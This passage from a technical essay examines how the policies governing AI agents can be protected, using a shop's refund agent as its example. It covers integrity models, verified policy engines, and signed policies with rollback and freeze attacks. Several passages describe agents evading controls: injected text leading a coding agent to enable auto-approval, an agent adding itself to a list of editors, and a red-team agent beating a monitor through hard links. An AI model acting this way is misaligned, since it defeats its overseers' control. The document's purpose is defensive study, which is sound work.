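| C2 | Transformation procedures must take valid data to valid data | Paying $140 also adds $140 to the order's total |
| C3 | The assignment of users to procedures must separate duties | Whoever drafts a new limit doesn't approve it |
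| C4 | Each procedure must log enough to reconstruct what it did | The log holds the proposal, price, verdict and time |
| C5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained input must act validly on, or reject, every possible value | Every proposal leads to a permitted refund, a referral or a refusal |
| E1 | Only certified procedures may change constrained items | No other program can write to the refund totals |
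| E2 | Users may run only the procedures listed for them, on the listed data | The agent can request a refund but can't request a policy change |
| E3 | The system must authenticate each user | The agent proves its identity with its own key |
| E4 | Only a procedure's certifier may change its list of users, and the certifier may not run it | The agent can't extend its own permissions |

Rule C5 resolves the difficulty with Biba's labels by letting the decision component read the low-integrity proposal and stay trusted, provided someone has checked what the component does with every value the proposal could contain. The agent still influences the high-integrity side of the system because it chooses the amount, but only within the limits the policy sets.

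The shop's policy, as first written, fails this check. It allows any refund that is no more than the order's price and no more than $200, so it allows a refund of −$140. A payment system might treat a negative refund as a charge to the customer's card. A negative refund would also reduce the total already refunded on the order, which would allow more to be refunded later. Many programming languages also have a special value, "not a number", for which every such comparison is false. If the agent supplies that value, none of the shop's three rules applies, and the policy gives no verdict.

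The fix is to reject any amount that is not a positive whole number of cents before applying the rules. Every accepted amount then falls into exactly one of three cases that the certifier must consider: it exceeds the price, it is within the price but above $200, or it is within both limits.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, had already listed general design principles that support building a checker like this. Fail-safe defaults means denying access unless it is permitted, so the checker refuses inputs that nobody foresaw. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, which makes certification under rule C5 easier. A certifier can cover every possible refund amount in a few lines of argument, but not every command that an agent might type into a server. Least privilege means giving each program only the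 rights it needs. The decision component only needs to read prices and return verdicts, so it doesn't need the payment credentials that the gateway holds.

Another of their principles, least common mechanism, is to minimize what different users share and all depend on. This is a reason not to run the agent and the component on one machine with the same libraries and temporary folders, since anything they share is a possible route from the low side to the high side.

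Certification under C5 guarantees only that the policy permits the refund, so a customer who lies about broken headphones still gets $140. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a related weakness in agents, which have to read outside data to make decisions and can be swayed by it even if they never mistake it for an instruction. A program that applies fixed rules is less exposed, because the proposal can affect the verdict only through the fields the rules mention. C5 is much harder to satisfy if the decision component is a language model, since a certifier would have to account for every text the model might read.

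### Who may change the policy

The policy is a constrained item, so any change to the file must go through a policy-change procedure, which has its own certifier and list of users. The agent runs the refund procedure, so under E4 it can't also certify that procedure or decide who may use it.

This separation would not stop the administrator who raised the limit to $20,000 at noon so that a friend could get a refund. The administrator never runs the refund procedure, and the friend gets the money by writing to the agent, so nobody has both certified and run the same procedure. Requiring a second person to approve every policy change would stop the fraud unless that person was also involved. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege and compared it to a lock that needs two keys.

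*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that build their own tools, applies separation of duties to files and permissions. An agent may edit a build script, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a hash of the exact bytes the person read, so any later edit cancels it. An agent may also grant permissions to agents it starts, but never to itself. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies the same principle to stored memories, raising trust in a memory only when at least two independent sources support it. The sources must come through separate authenticated channels or separate administrations, because otherwise one attacker could pose as both.

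Self-approval is harder to rule out when agents rewrite their own software, because a new version might certify itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that its protocol excludes self-certification when agents replace, copy or roll back their software. The proof assumes that every protected action goes through the check and that the records are authentic. These assumptions largely concern the integrity of the decision component, so the proof can't establish that integrity.

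An agent can also shape the policy without breaking any rule about who may change it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) considers an agent that has no administrative rights but drafts the text that an authorized person adopts. If the shop's manager asks the agent to tidy up the refund rules and approves the result after a quick look, a person has approved the change, as the model requires, but the agent has written the policy. The paper adds that older models of administration cannot describe such an agent because they cover only who holds administrative permissions.

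The same paper identifies a way to change what the policy allows without editing its text. If the shop requires approval for refunds on electronics, someone can remove that requirement for headphones by moving them into the category "accessories". A tool that compares the old and new policies will find no difference. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the fix is to make the product categories constrained data items too.

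### Policies that can authorize their own amendment

Some policies contain rules about who may change them, and the power to change a policy can be hard to recognize. Suppose a settings file lists the people and programs that may edit the refund policy. The file also holds the shop's opening hours, so the agent is allowed to edit it. The agent isn't on the list, but it can add itself and then edit the policy.

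*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses such a case in a coding agent. Text planted in a source file leads the agent to write a setting that turns on automatic approval. The agent can then run a command that the monitor would have denied. Revoking approval for the command isn't enough, because the agent is still allowed to write the setting that restores it. One repair stops the agent from writing settings once it has read anything untrusted, and switches off any automatic approval that is already on. The other gives the agent no access to the configuration.

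*When Answering Is Administering* (2026) studies a deployed coding-agent runtime in which the reply to a permission request can change the policy, so a party that can answer requests may gain an administrator's power. The paper contrasts this runtime with SELinux, a Linux access-control system that treats asking for a decision and loading a new policy as different operations.

These examples are short enough to find by inspection. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no method can find every such chain in every system. They described a system's permissions as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. If certain rights are present, a command can change the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects.

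A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that didn't contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting table, can leak a given right. For the shop, the right would be permission to edit the refund policy. Harrison and colleagues advised removing trusted subjects, such as the manager, from the table before asking, because the manager could always give the right away and the answer would trivially be yes.

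Their proof shows that such commands can imitate any computer program. It uses the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along an endless tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues built a copy of the machine out of permissions:

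1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. The first subject owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the machine's present position.
3. Each possible move becomes a command, which deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine moves past the last cell used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

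The system leaks the right that represents the final state exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could answer every safety question could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. There is even a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm answers the safety question correctly for every starting table.

If a policy can authorize its own amendment, nobody can build a checker that accepts any such policy and always reports correctly whether the agent could eventually gain control of it. A particular self-amending policy may still be safe, and it may be possible to prove that it is. Harrison and colleagues concluded that people who verify operating systems must work on restricted or individual cases. A policy that can't grant rights is one such restricted case. Its table never changes, so a single lookup shows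 whether the agent may edit the policy.

### Restrictions that make the question answerable

Harrison and colleagues found that safety becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. They conceded that this is too restrictive for real systems, because a program that creates a file normally records its owner in the same step, which takes two operations. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2013) corrected a mistake in the 1976 proof about how hard this restricted problem is. As far as they knew, nobody had reported the mistake before.

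Banning the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, because the table can then take only finitely many forms. Even with 10 subjects, 20 objects and four kinds of right, though, there are still 800 possible entries, each either present or absent, which gives 2⁸⁰⁰ possible tables, or more than 10²⁴⁰. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem without creation is as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Such problems probably take exponential time in the worst case.

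An algorithm can decide safety for some more specialized designs. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which this takes time proportional to the system's size. *Subjects, Not Authors* describes later models that made safety decidable by adding structure, for example by assigning permissions to roles and limiting which assignments each administrator may change.

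The policy language also affects whether a policy can be checked. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that if rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether they are zero, no algorithm can always tell whether a policy rules anything out. A more restricted language in the paper avoids this problem and can still require authentication before access or cap the amount sent to each recipient. A shop may therefore lose little by accepting the restrictions.

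A fixed ceiling is probably the simplest restriction for a policy that an agent may adjust. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) separates an agent's current authority, which can change, from a ceiling that the user sets and the agent cannot change at run time. If *P*ₜ is the set of actions allowed at time *t* and *B* is the ceiling, the system accepts an amendment only if *P*ₜ₊₁ ⊆ *B*. No sequence of amendments can then allow an action outside *B*. The shop could let an agent set the approval limit anywhere between $0 and $200. Nobody can predict which limits the agent will choose, but every refund above $200 would still need a person's approval.

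This method loses some precision because it treats everything under the ceiling as something the agent might obtain. It also requires someone other than the agent to control the ceiling. The paper describes a related rule in Progent, a system that restricts agents' tool calls. Progent silently accepts changes that narrow a policy and requires approval for changes that expand it. Narrowing has to shrink the set of allowed actions, because deleting a rule that denies something makes the policy shorter but allows more. Narrowing can also do harm, since an agent that lowers the limit to $0 sends every refund to the shop's employees.

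### What the models leave out

Integrity models protect a bad policy as well as a good one. Biba made this point by comparing a system to a person with integrity, who acts consistently with a standard that may or may not be good. The faulty $500 refund rule in AWS's guide to Cedar satisfies every requirement about integrity labels. Under Clark and Wilson's model, a certifier might catch the fault, but only by comparing the code with the written requirement.

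Careful rule-writing cannot fully solve the problem when a policy has to judge programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that no finite set of machine-checkable rules will approve all the safe plans and no others. One of its examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a script searches for an exception and refunds $5,000 when it finds one, predicting whether it will ever pay requires settling the conjecture. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) similarly shows that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. A gateway can avoid the prediction by waiting until the script proposes the $5,000 refund and comparing the amount with the limit. These results therefore matter much more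 for agents that submit scripts than for agents that submit refund forms.

False facts also get through, because an integrity level reflects how much people trust a source, not whether its contents are true. If an employee entitled to set prices enters the false $190 for the cable, the entry gets a high integrity level, and a verification procedure can find the error only by checking prices against another source. The levels can also be wrong. *Kairos* depends on a policy that assigns the initial labels in advance, and Biba acknowledged that his guarantee holds only as far as people assign levels properly.

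The proofs also assume that the machine behaves as the model describes. Biba's proof for the low-water mark assumes that each access is indivisible and that no two overlap. Real programs can violate that assumption, as when two refund requests both read a total of $0 before either records its payment. Biba left hardware reliability out of his study, noting that nobody had designed the hardware with proof in mind and that exhaustive testing might be the only feasible check. If the policy stores the $200 limit as 20,000 cents, a memory fault that flips one bit can turn it into 1,068,576 cents, or more than $10,000, although no subject in the model has written anything.

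## Machine-checked proofs about policy engines

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Lean, the proof assistant used in much of the work on policy engines, is also a programming language, so people can write a decision component in it and prove theorems about that component.

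For the shop, one theorem might be that for every amount *a* and every price *p*, if *a* > *p* then the verdict is "deny". The proof covers every pair of numbers, whereas a million tests could miss the one pair that gets the wrong verdict. The kernel has checked the proof, so readers don't have to trust the person who wrote it. They do still need to read the definitions and the theorem, because Lean can also check a proof about the wrong rule or about a program that the shop doesn't run.

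When a vendor calls a decision component "verified", the word could refer to any of three claims:

- **The engine follows its specification.** This claim is false if the policy denies a $400 refund on a $350 order and the engine allows it anyway.
- **The policy says what its authors meant.** AWS's sample refund rule, which leaves out refunds of exactly $500, fails here.
- **Every action reaches the engine.** This is false if a developer has given the agent a second refund tool that calls the payment system directly.

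Each claim can be true while the other two are false, so each needs its own evidence.

### What Amazon proved about Cedar

The most thoroughly documented case is Cedar, the language customers use to write policies for AWS's agent gateway. In *Cedar* (2024), Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues explain that every policy either permits or forbids something. The engine evaluates the policies relevant to a request and allows the request exactly when the conditions of at least one permitting policy hold and those of no forbidding policy do.

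Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how the team checked this engine. They wrote it twice. One version is a short model in Lean, 1,673 lines long, which serves as the specification. The other, which customers use, is 15,693 lines of Rust, a language suited to fast production software. The team then proved seven properties of the Lean model:

1. If any forbidding policy holds, the engine denies the request.
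2. If no permitting policy holds, the engine denies the request.
3. If the engine allows a request, some permitting policy held.
4. The order of the policies, and any duplicates among them, make no difference.
5. To save time, the engine skips policies that can't apply to a request, and skipping them never changes the decision.
6. If Cedar's validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name.
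7. Every function in the model finishes.

The first three follow almost directly from the decision rule. The sixth took far more work, and 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof are about the validator.

That effort matters because Cedar's engine ignores any policy whose evaluation causes an error. Suppose the shop permits refunds up to $200 and forbids refunds above the order's price, but somebody misspells "price" in the forbidding policy. The policy then causes an error on every request, the engine ignores it, and a $190 refund on a $20 cable goes through. The first property is still true, since the forbidding policy never held. The validator would have caught the misspelling by comparing the policy with a schema, a list of the data fields that exist. But running the validator is optional, and its guarantee applies only if requests and data match the schema.

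### Comparing the model with the production code

The theorems are about the Lean model, not the Rust code that customers run. To close this gap, the team considered compiling and shipping the Lean version, but few developers know Lean, and faults in the generated code would have been hard to trace. They also considered proving theorems about the Rust code directly, but in 2024 the tools for that could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

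They tested the two versions against each other instead. A generator produces millions of random policies, data sets and requests, runs them through both versions and reports any disagreement. For parts with no Lean model, such as the parser that reads a policy's text, the tests check a property of the Rust code alone, for instance that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. Each test runs for six hours a day. Disselkoen and colleagues report these results:

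| Method | Faults | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and proofs | 4 | Validator |
| Comparing the Lean and Rust versions | 10 | Evaluation of requests (6), validator (4) |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | Parser and formatter (8), validator (3) |
| Known faults that random testing missed | 9 | Evaluator, validator, parsers, programming interface |

The counts of 4 faults found by proof and 21 found by testing don't show which method is better, because the methods mostly examined different things. Proof could not have found the parser's faults because nobody had modelled the parser. One of the four faults found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random inputs almost never trigger this fault, so it was among the nine that testing missed. Some disagreements came from mistakes in the Lean model, which wrongly rejected one valid form of internet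 address, for example.

The most worrying of the nine was in the Rust code for "in", the operator that checks whether a user or resource belongs to a group. Many access rules depend on that operator, and the random inputs never exposed the fault. Useful inputs are hard to generate. In one typical run, 35.5% of the generated conditions were just "true" or "false", which test almost none of the engine. The team added a generator that cut that share to 9.7%.

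All these faults are fixed. The counts come from Cedar's own developers as of 2024. They support a fairly strong claim about the model and the weaker claim that the production code agreed with the model on a very large number of inputs.

### Whether the policy says what its authors meant

Cedar's designers also kept the language simple enough for automatic analysis. A tool translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or establishes that none exist. The tool can compare two sets of policies by searching for a request that one allows and the other denies. If none exists, the sets are equivalent. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

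In one example, a to-do list application doesn't allow interns to create lists. When somebody tidies up the policies, the tool reports that an intern, Aaron, can no longer see the lists he already owns, because the rewritten rule blocks interns from viewing lists as well as creating them. Comparing AWS's $500 rule with a corrected version would similarly show that the two differ on a refund of exactly $500. Somebody still has to write the corrected version, or at least suspect that one is needed.

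Some intentions can't be expressed in the language at all. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that Cedar can permit or forbid an action but can't attach a duty to it. The shop might want to allow refunds above $100 on condition that the agent tells the fraud team within an hour. In Cedar, the policy writer would have to add a separate rule that checks for evidence of an earlier notice. Joshi and colleagues propose a language with built-in duties, exemptions from those duties, and rules about which authority prevails in a conflict. A richer language can express more of what people want, but a proof then has more to cover.

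Cedar also judges each request separately, so its seven properties don't cover whether two $175 refunds should go through on a $350 order. Amazon has begun to address this for agents. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's Dogwood, announced in August 2026, extends Cedar with rules about the history of an agent's tool calls. Strands Box, announced in October, uses Dogwood to control a sandbox with its own shell, Python and network access. Cedar's theorems don't automatically extend to these additions, and the comparison in *Tether* doesn't credit Dogwood with any proofs about whole sequences of actions. That comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, most of them at Google.

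### FORGE and the history behind an action

FORGE, the Datalog monitor, lets policy rules depend on earlier events. It records each message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links every event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Rules can follow these links, so a policy can mark an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and then deny any outgoing email that is both tainted and dependent on a secret file. Soufflé, an existing Datalog engine, computes the verdict. It always reaches one because evaluating Datalog rules over a finite set of facts always finishes.

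Palumbo and colleagues argue that an action the policy denies will never run if every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee also depends on FORGE's trusted computing base being intact, and it excludes policies that let the agent change the policy itself. Their account of what enforcement would require is precise, but they assume that every relevant action reaches the monitor.

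The experiments illustrate how much depends on that premise. On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs when the only defence was repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9%, or 0.2% excluding attacks whose forbidden tool calls FORGE had blocked. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in that deployment.

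FORGE reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. In a separate test, a group of agents researching drug side effects made 40 unauthorized queries to a US government drug database over 15 trials without FORGE. With it, they made none, and their answers were just as accurate. The median decision in a customer-service test took less than a millisecond.

People can write FORGE's rules themselves or have a language model translate them from ordinary English. Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule corresponds to a requirement, but they do not guarantee that the translation is right.

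### Tether and the effects of a command

FORGE requires each tool's effects to be known in advance. That is easy for a refund form, but an agent with a command line can run a script whose effects nobody can reliably predict from its text. Tether runs the command first, then decides whether to keep the results.

The command runs in a layer over the real file system, so its changes can be discarded, and a local proxy holds back any network traffic. Tether records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open, read or write a file or connect to another machine. It then translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload, and a monitor written in Lean checks each one. If the monitor allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic.

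The monitor keeps a confidentiality label for every file and network address, and one for the agent's working memory. Writing σ(*x*) for the label of *x*, and ⊔ for the stricter of two labels, the main updates are:

- when the agent reads file *r*, its own label *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*);
- when it copies file *s* to *d*, σ(*d*) becomes σ(*s*) ⊔ *l*, where *l* is the label of the folder that holds *d*.

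Suppose the shop's agent uploads a public sales report to an outside website, and the monitor allows it. The agent then copies the customers' addresses into the report, and the report takes on the label "Sensitive". If the agent runs the same upload command again, the monitor refuses it. The monitor would still refuse if the addresses had first passed through ten temporary files, because the label follows each copy.

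Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove that adding a permissive rule never cancels a denial, that no rule can bypass a policy marked as required, that order doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves every label unchanged. They also proved seven statements about the 24-rule policy in their experiments. One is that data labelled "Secret" never enters the agent's working memory, however long the sequence of allowed actions. These seven statements help people check whether the policy does what its writers intended, because a short statement about secrets is much easier to read and agree on than 24 interacting rules. A language model helped write the proofs, which is acceptable because Lean's kernel checks them.

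The prototype runs the same Lean definitions that the proofs are about, so, unlike Cedar, it has no second version to compare with them. But no proof covers the translation from system calls to actions. If Tether fails to detect a copy, the label will be wrong even though the monitor's reasoning is correct. The team tested the translation with random sequences of file operations and with an AI agent told to defeat the monitor. The agent initially succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After three rounds of repairs, it succeeded in none. This is encouraging, but Anderson's panel would have called it weak evidence.

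On two benchmarks of recorded coding work, Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Seventeen of the false alarms came from reads of secret or sensitive files, such as when a search command opens every file on the machine. The scope excludes background processes and databases, which Tether doesn't model, although a stricter policy can block them outright. It also excludes runs that can be judged only by reading their content, such as when an agent sabotages code in a file it is allowed to edit. These made up 28.2% of the other runs that the team could replay on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other. The team also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so Tether may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

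### Isolation beneath the engine

Tether's trusted computing base includes the operating system's kernel, the core that controls memory and hardware. An agent that broke into the kernel could rewrite the monitor, but Sistla and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope. General-purpose kernels such as Linux are too large to prove correct with current methods.

The seL4 microkernel is small enough for machine-checked proof. Its developers used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that its C code follows a formal specification, and in 2011 they published a proof of integrity. The integrity theorem relies on a policy that defines which programs may affect which others. In simplified form, when a program runs and makes any call to the kernel, the only objects that can change are those the policy allows that program to change. A companion theorem shows that programs can't acquire rights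 beyond the policy. For this restricted kind of system, the companion theorem resolves the safety question that Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable in general.

The shop could put the agent in one compartment, the policy engine in a second, and the gateway with its payment credentials in a third. The agent could send proposals to the engine but could not alter its memory. If only the gateway's compartment had network access, the agent could reach the payment system only through the gateway. seL4's theorem is therefore unusually relevant to the claim that every action reaches the engine.

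The 2011 proof rests on several assumptions:

- the processor and memory behave as the model describes, without faults;
- the compiler translates the C code correctly, although later work checked the compiled program for some processors;
- the assembly code, the start-up code and the code that manages the processor's caches are correct;
- devices that can write directly to memory are absent, trusted or confined by hardware;
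- the programs start with the rights that the policy describes, and the policy doesn't let one compartment hand rights to another.

The shop would also need a hardware measurement as evidence that its machine had loaded this kernel and not an altered one. The compartments also have to match the threat. For example, if the agent and the decision component both run on one copy of Linux inside a single compartment, the theorem gives no protection between them.

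| System | The engine follows its specification | The policy says what its authors meant | Every action reaches the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Proved for the Lean model, tested for the Rust code | The analysis finds differences between two policies | Left to the application |
| FORGE | Relies on Soufflé and the monitor's code | Checks on translated rules, without a guarantee | Assumed |
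| Tether | Proved for the monitor, which runs the same definitions | Seven statements proved for one policy | Tested for the translation from system calls |
| seL4 | Proved for the kernel, not for an engine running on it | Not addressed | Proved for the boundaries between compartments, if the shop sets them up correctly |

The middle column has the least proof, and better tools can only partly change that, because a proof assistant can compare a policy with another formal statement but not with what the shop's manager had in mind. The manager can make that second comparison easier by asking for a few short statements that must always hold, such as "no order is ever refunded for more than its price", and reading them closely.

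## Signed policies and control over who may change them

Once the manager is satisfied with the refund policy, the decision component must load that policy and no other. A digital signature helps ensure this, but the protection also depends on who holds the signing keys and what else the component checks before it loads the file.

### The life of a signed policy

One person at the shop drafts a new version, and another reviews it, preferably by testing it as well as reading it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends running a new policy in a flag-only mode at first, so that the engine logs the policy's results without acting on them. In the paper's framework, each policy returns the probability that an action breaks it, and the engine combines these into the probability that the action breaks at least one policy. If five policies each return 10%,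 the combined probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Adding one more reasonable-looking policy can therefore push ordinary refunds over the threshold for blocking, and a trial run can reveal this before any customer is refused.

The reviewers then sign the exact file they reviewed, and the shop puts it in the policy store. From there the decision component downloads it and makes five checks:

1. **Signature.** The file matches its signature under a key the component knows.
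2. **Signer's authority.** The owner of that key may sign refund policies. A valid signature from the warehouse manager, who signs only shipping rules, isn't enough.
3. **Version number.** The version is no lower than the highest one the component has already accepted.
4. **Expiry.** The policy's last valid date has not passed.
5. **Intended system.** The file names the live refund gateway. The shop's test system might have a signed policy with no refund limit, since no real money moves there, and an intruder could try to install it on the live system.

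The version, expiry date and system name have to be inside the signed file, because an intruder could rewrite anything the signature doesn't cover.

If all five checks pass, the component loads the same copy it checked and switches to it in one step, so it never applies a mixture of old and new rules to a request. Wu and colleagues require every change of content to have a new version identifier, so two different files can't both be version 7. The shop may also need to revoke a policy or a signing key before it expires. It can revoke a policy by issuing a higher version, but to revoke a key it has to tell every component to stop trusting that key, in a message that an intruder can't forge or block indefinitely.

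### Rolling back to version 5

Suppose version 5 of the refund policy let the agent refund up to $2,000 without human approval. After repeated fraud, the shop issued version 7, which lowered the cap to $200. The same manager signed both, and neither has expired.

An intruder who can write to the policy store, but has no signing key, replaces version 7 with version 5. Version 5 has a valid signature from a manager who had the authority to sign it, and it names the right system, so a component that checked only these things would load it. With 1,000 conversations a day, the limit on unapproved refunds would rise from $200,000 to $2 million a day, although no refund could exceed the price of its order.

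A stored minimum version prevents the component from loading a policy older than one it has already accepted. The component keeps a number *m*, the highest version it has accepted. When it receives version *v*, it refuses the file if *v* < *m*. Otherwise it makes the remaining checks and, if they pass, loads the policy and sets *m* to *v*. After loading version 7 it has *m* = 7, so it refuses version 5.

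The intruder may then attack *m*, the minimum version the component will accept. Restoring the whole disk from a backup made before version 7 brings back both the old policy and the old minimum, so *m* needs to be stored where restoring a backup can't reset it. A newly installed component has no record of earlier versions, so the installer has to give it a starting minimum. Otherwise the component will accept version 5 as its first policy.

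Under this rule, if version 7 is faulty and the manager wants the previous policy back, someone has to sign its text again as version 8. An attacker who gets one policy signed can also abuse the rule by giving that policy the highest number the field can hold. The component will then reject every genuine update as a rollback. The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, calls this a fast-forward attack. Recovering from it requires a way to reset *m*, and that reset needs as much protection as the policy.

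### Withholding version 7

An intruder who controls the connection to the policy store can get a similar result without sending a policy older than the one the component already has. The intruder blocks version 7 when the shop issues it and keeps supplying version 5. The component has never received anything newer, so *m* is still 5 and the version check passes. The Update Framework's *Security* page calls this an indefinite freeze attack, and its remedy is to make trust expire unless someone renews it.

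The remedy helps more when signatures expire sooner. If version 5 is valid until 31 December and the shop issues version 7 on 1 July, the intruder can use the old $2,000 cap for six months. If each signature lasts 24 hours and the shop renews it every day, the intruder can use the old cap for at most a day. When version 5 expires, the component should refuse refunds or send them all to employees. The intruder can still disrupt refunds, but can no longer profit from the old cap.

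In The Update Framework, protection against an attack means that the attack fails, even if the update doesn't arrive, because anyone who controls the connection can always block updates. The client must notice that it can't get updates, but the framework leaves the response to the application. If an organization only logs a warning and keeps using the expired policy, the expiry date gives it almost no protection.

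With daily renewal, a manager who has to sign the same file every morning will probably stop reading it. A program could sign instead, but its key would have to be on a machine connected to the network, where intruders are most likely to steal it.

### Separate roles for separate keys

The Update Framework avoids this problem by dividing signing among several roles. Work on it began in 2009, drawing on research in which Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update Linux software. The framework does not interpret the files it delivers, so a policy can take the place of a software package. It has four main roles, which the shop might assign like this:

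| Role | What it signs | Who signs in the shop | What a thief with enough of its keys could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Any three of five directors, with keys kept offline | Replace the other roles' keys, then install any policy |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved policy | Any two of three managers, with keys kept offline | Approve any policy, once the snapshot and timestamp files reflect the change |
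| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | The publishing server | With the timestamp key as well, present a combination of files that never existed together |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | A program, every hour | Make an old snapshot look current until the other files expire |

The decision component follows the chain from the bottom of the table upwards. The timestamp file contains the hash of the snapshot file, which lists the version of the targets file, which contains the hash of the policy. The managers sign version 7 once, and the program signs a new timestamp every hour. If each timestamp expires after two hours, an intruder who blocks the connection can't keep version 5 in use for longer. The hourly key can't approve a policy, so stealing it gains the intruder little. The specification forbids automated keys in any role that clients ultimately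 rely on for the files they install.

Each role also has a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign before a client accepts the file. With a threshold of two out of three, a thief with one manager's key can't approve a policy, and the shop can still issue updates if a manager loses a key. The component must count each key only once, or the thief could sign twice. With this threshold, the component itself enforces the second approval that the administrator's $20,000 limit lacked. The threshold gives much less protection if the managers keep all three keys on the same laptop. The framework also allows a single key for every role, though its specification describes this as insecure.

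The targets role can delegate part of its authority, for instance by letting the warehouse manager sign shipping rules but not refund rules. To revoke the delegation, the managers sign a new targets file that omits it. Replacing a stolen root key is also routine as long as the thief has fewer keys than the threshold. If the thief has enough, the shop must deliver new root keys some other way, and the specification warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible because the attackers have probably installed malware already. The framework doesn't secure the first installation either, so the component has to arrive with genuine root keys.

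*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from Sigstore, a project that provides tools for signing software, calls the hourly signatures "by far the most controversial part" of the framework and describes the threat they address as pretty narrow. That seems right for a company that changes its policy once a year, by hand, on one server. The signatures are easier to justify when a company must quickly lower a limit on hundreds of machines after a fraud, because whoever is delaying the change then makes money from each day of delay.

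### Signed bundles in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine that loads its rules and data from an archive called a bundle. According to the *opa-sign* manual page, the signing command creates a file containing one JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data, which lists the bundle's files and their SHA-256 hashes. To verify the bundle, Open Policy Agent checks that each listed file is present and that its contents match the listed hash. The signature covers data as well as rules, so if the shop puts its product categories in the bundle, moving headphones into "accessories" requires a new signature.

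The engine has to read a bundle before checking it, so an attacker can also send a small compressed file that expands until it fills the machine's memory. The package documentation on pkg.go.dev (2025) shows a default limit of one gigabyte to guard against this.

The token in the manual's example contains file names, hashes and the name of the hash algorithm. It has no version number or expiry date, so version 5 of a policy would still pass the signature check after version 7 is released. Adding those fields helps only if something checks them before the engine loads the rules. An organization could write that check itself or deliver its bundles through The Update Framework.

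The default signing method is an ordinary digital signature. According to a user's guide, *Chap 6. OPA Bundle*, the engine also accepts HMAC, in which the signer and the verifier share one secret. With HMAC, every decision component holds a secret that can sign policies, so an intruder who reads it on one machine can forge policies for all the components.

Threshold signing also exists in policy products. SUSE's *Secure supply chain* guide explains how several people can sign the same policy for Kubewarden, a policy engine for Kubernetes, which is widely used to run software across many machines. SUSE's *Verification configuration format*, which documents a forthcoming release, describes how an administrator can require either all the listed signatures or a minimum number of them.

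### Keeping the keys, and losing them

A thief who copies the only key that can sign refund policies can pass all five checks. The thief writes a policy with a $20,000 limit, numbers it version 8, gives it a distant expiry date, names the live gateway and signs it. The thief can also write any signing date into the file, so the shop can't use dates to tell genuine policies from forgeries. The shop has to withdraw the key from every component and sign the genuine policy again with a new key, but this doesn't recover money already paid out.

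A hardware security module makes the private key much harder to copy because it generates the key internally and signs files on request without releasing it. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a demonstration agent that handles returns, for which Google recommends keeping the key in such a module. The agent signs each change it makes to the refund database. If someone later alters a $149 refund to $10,000, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alert. The published code simulates the module with an HMAC key, so running it doesn't test the hardware.

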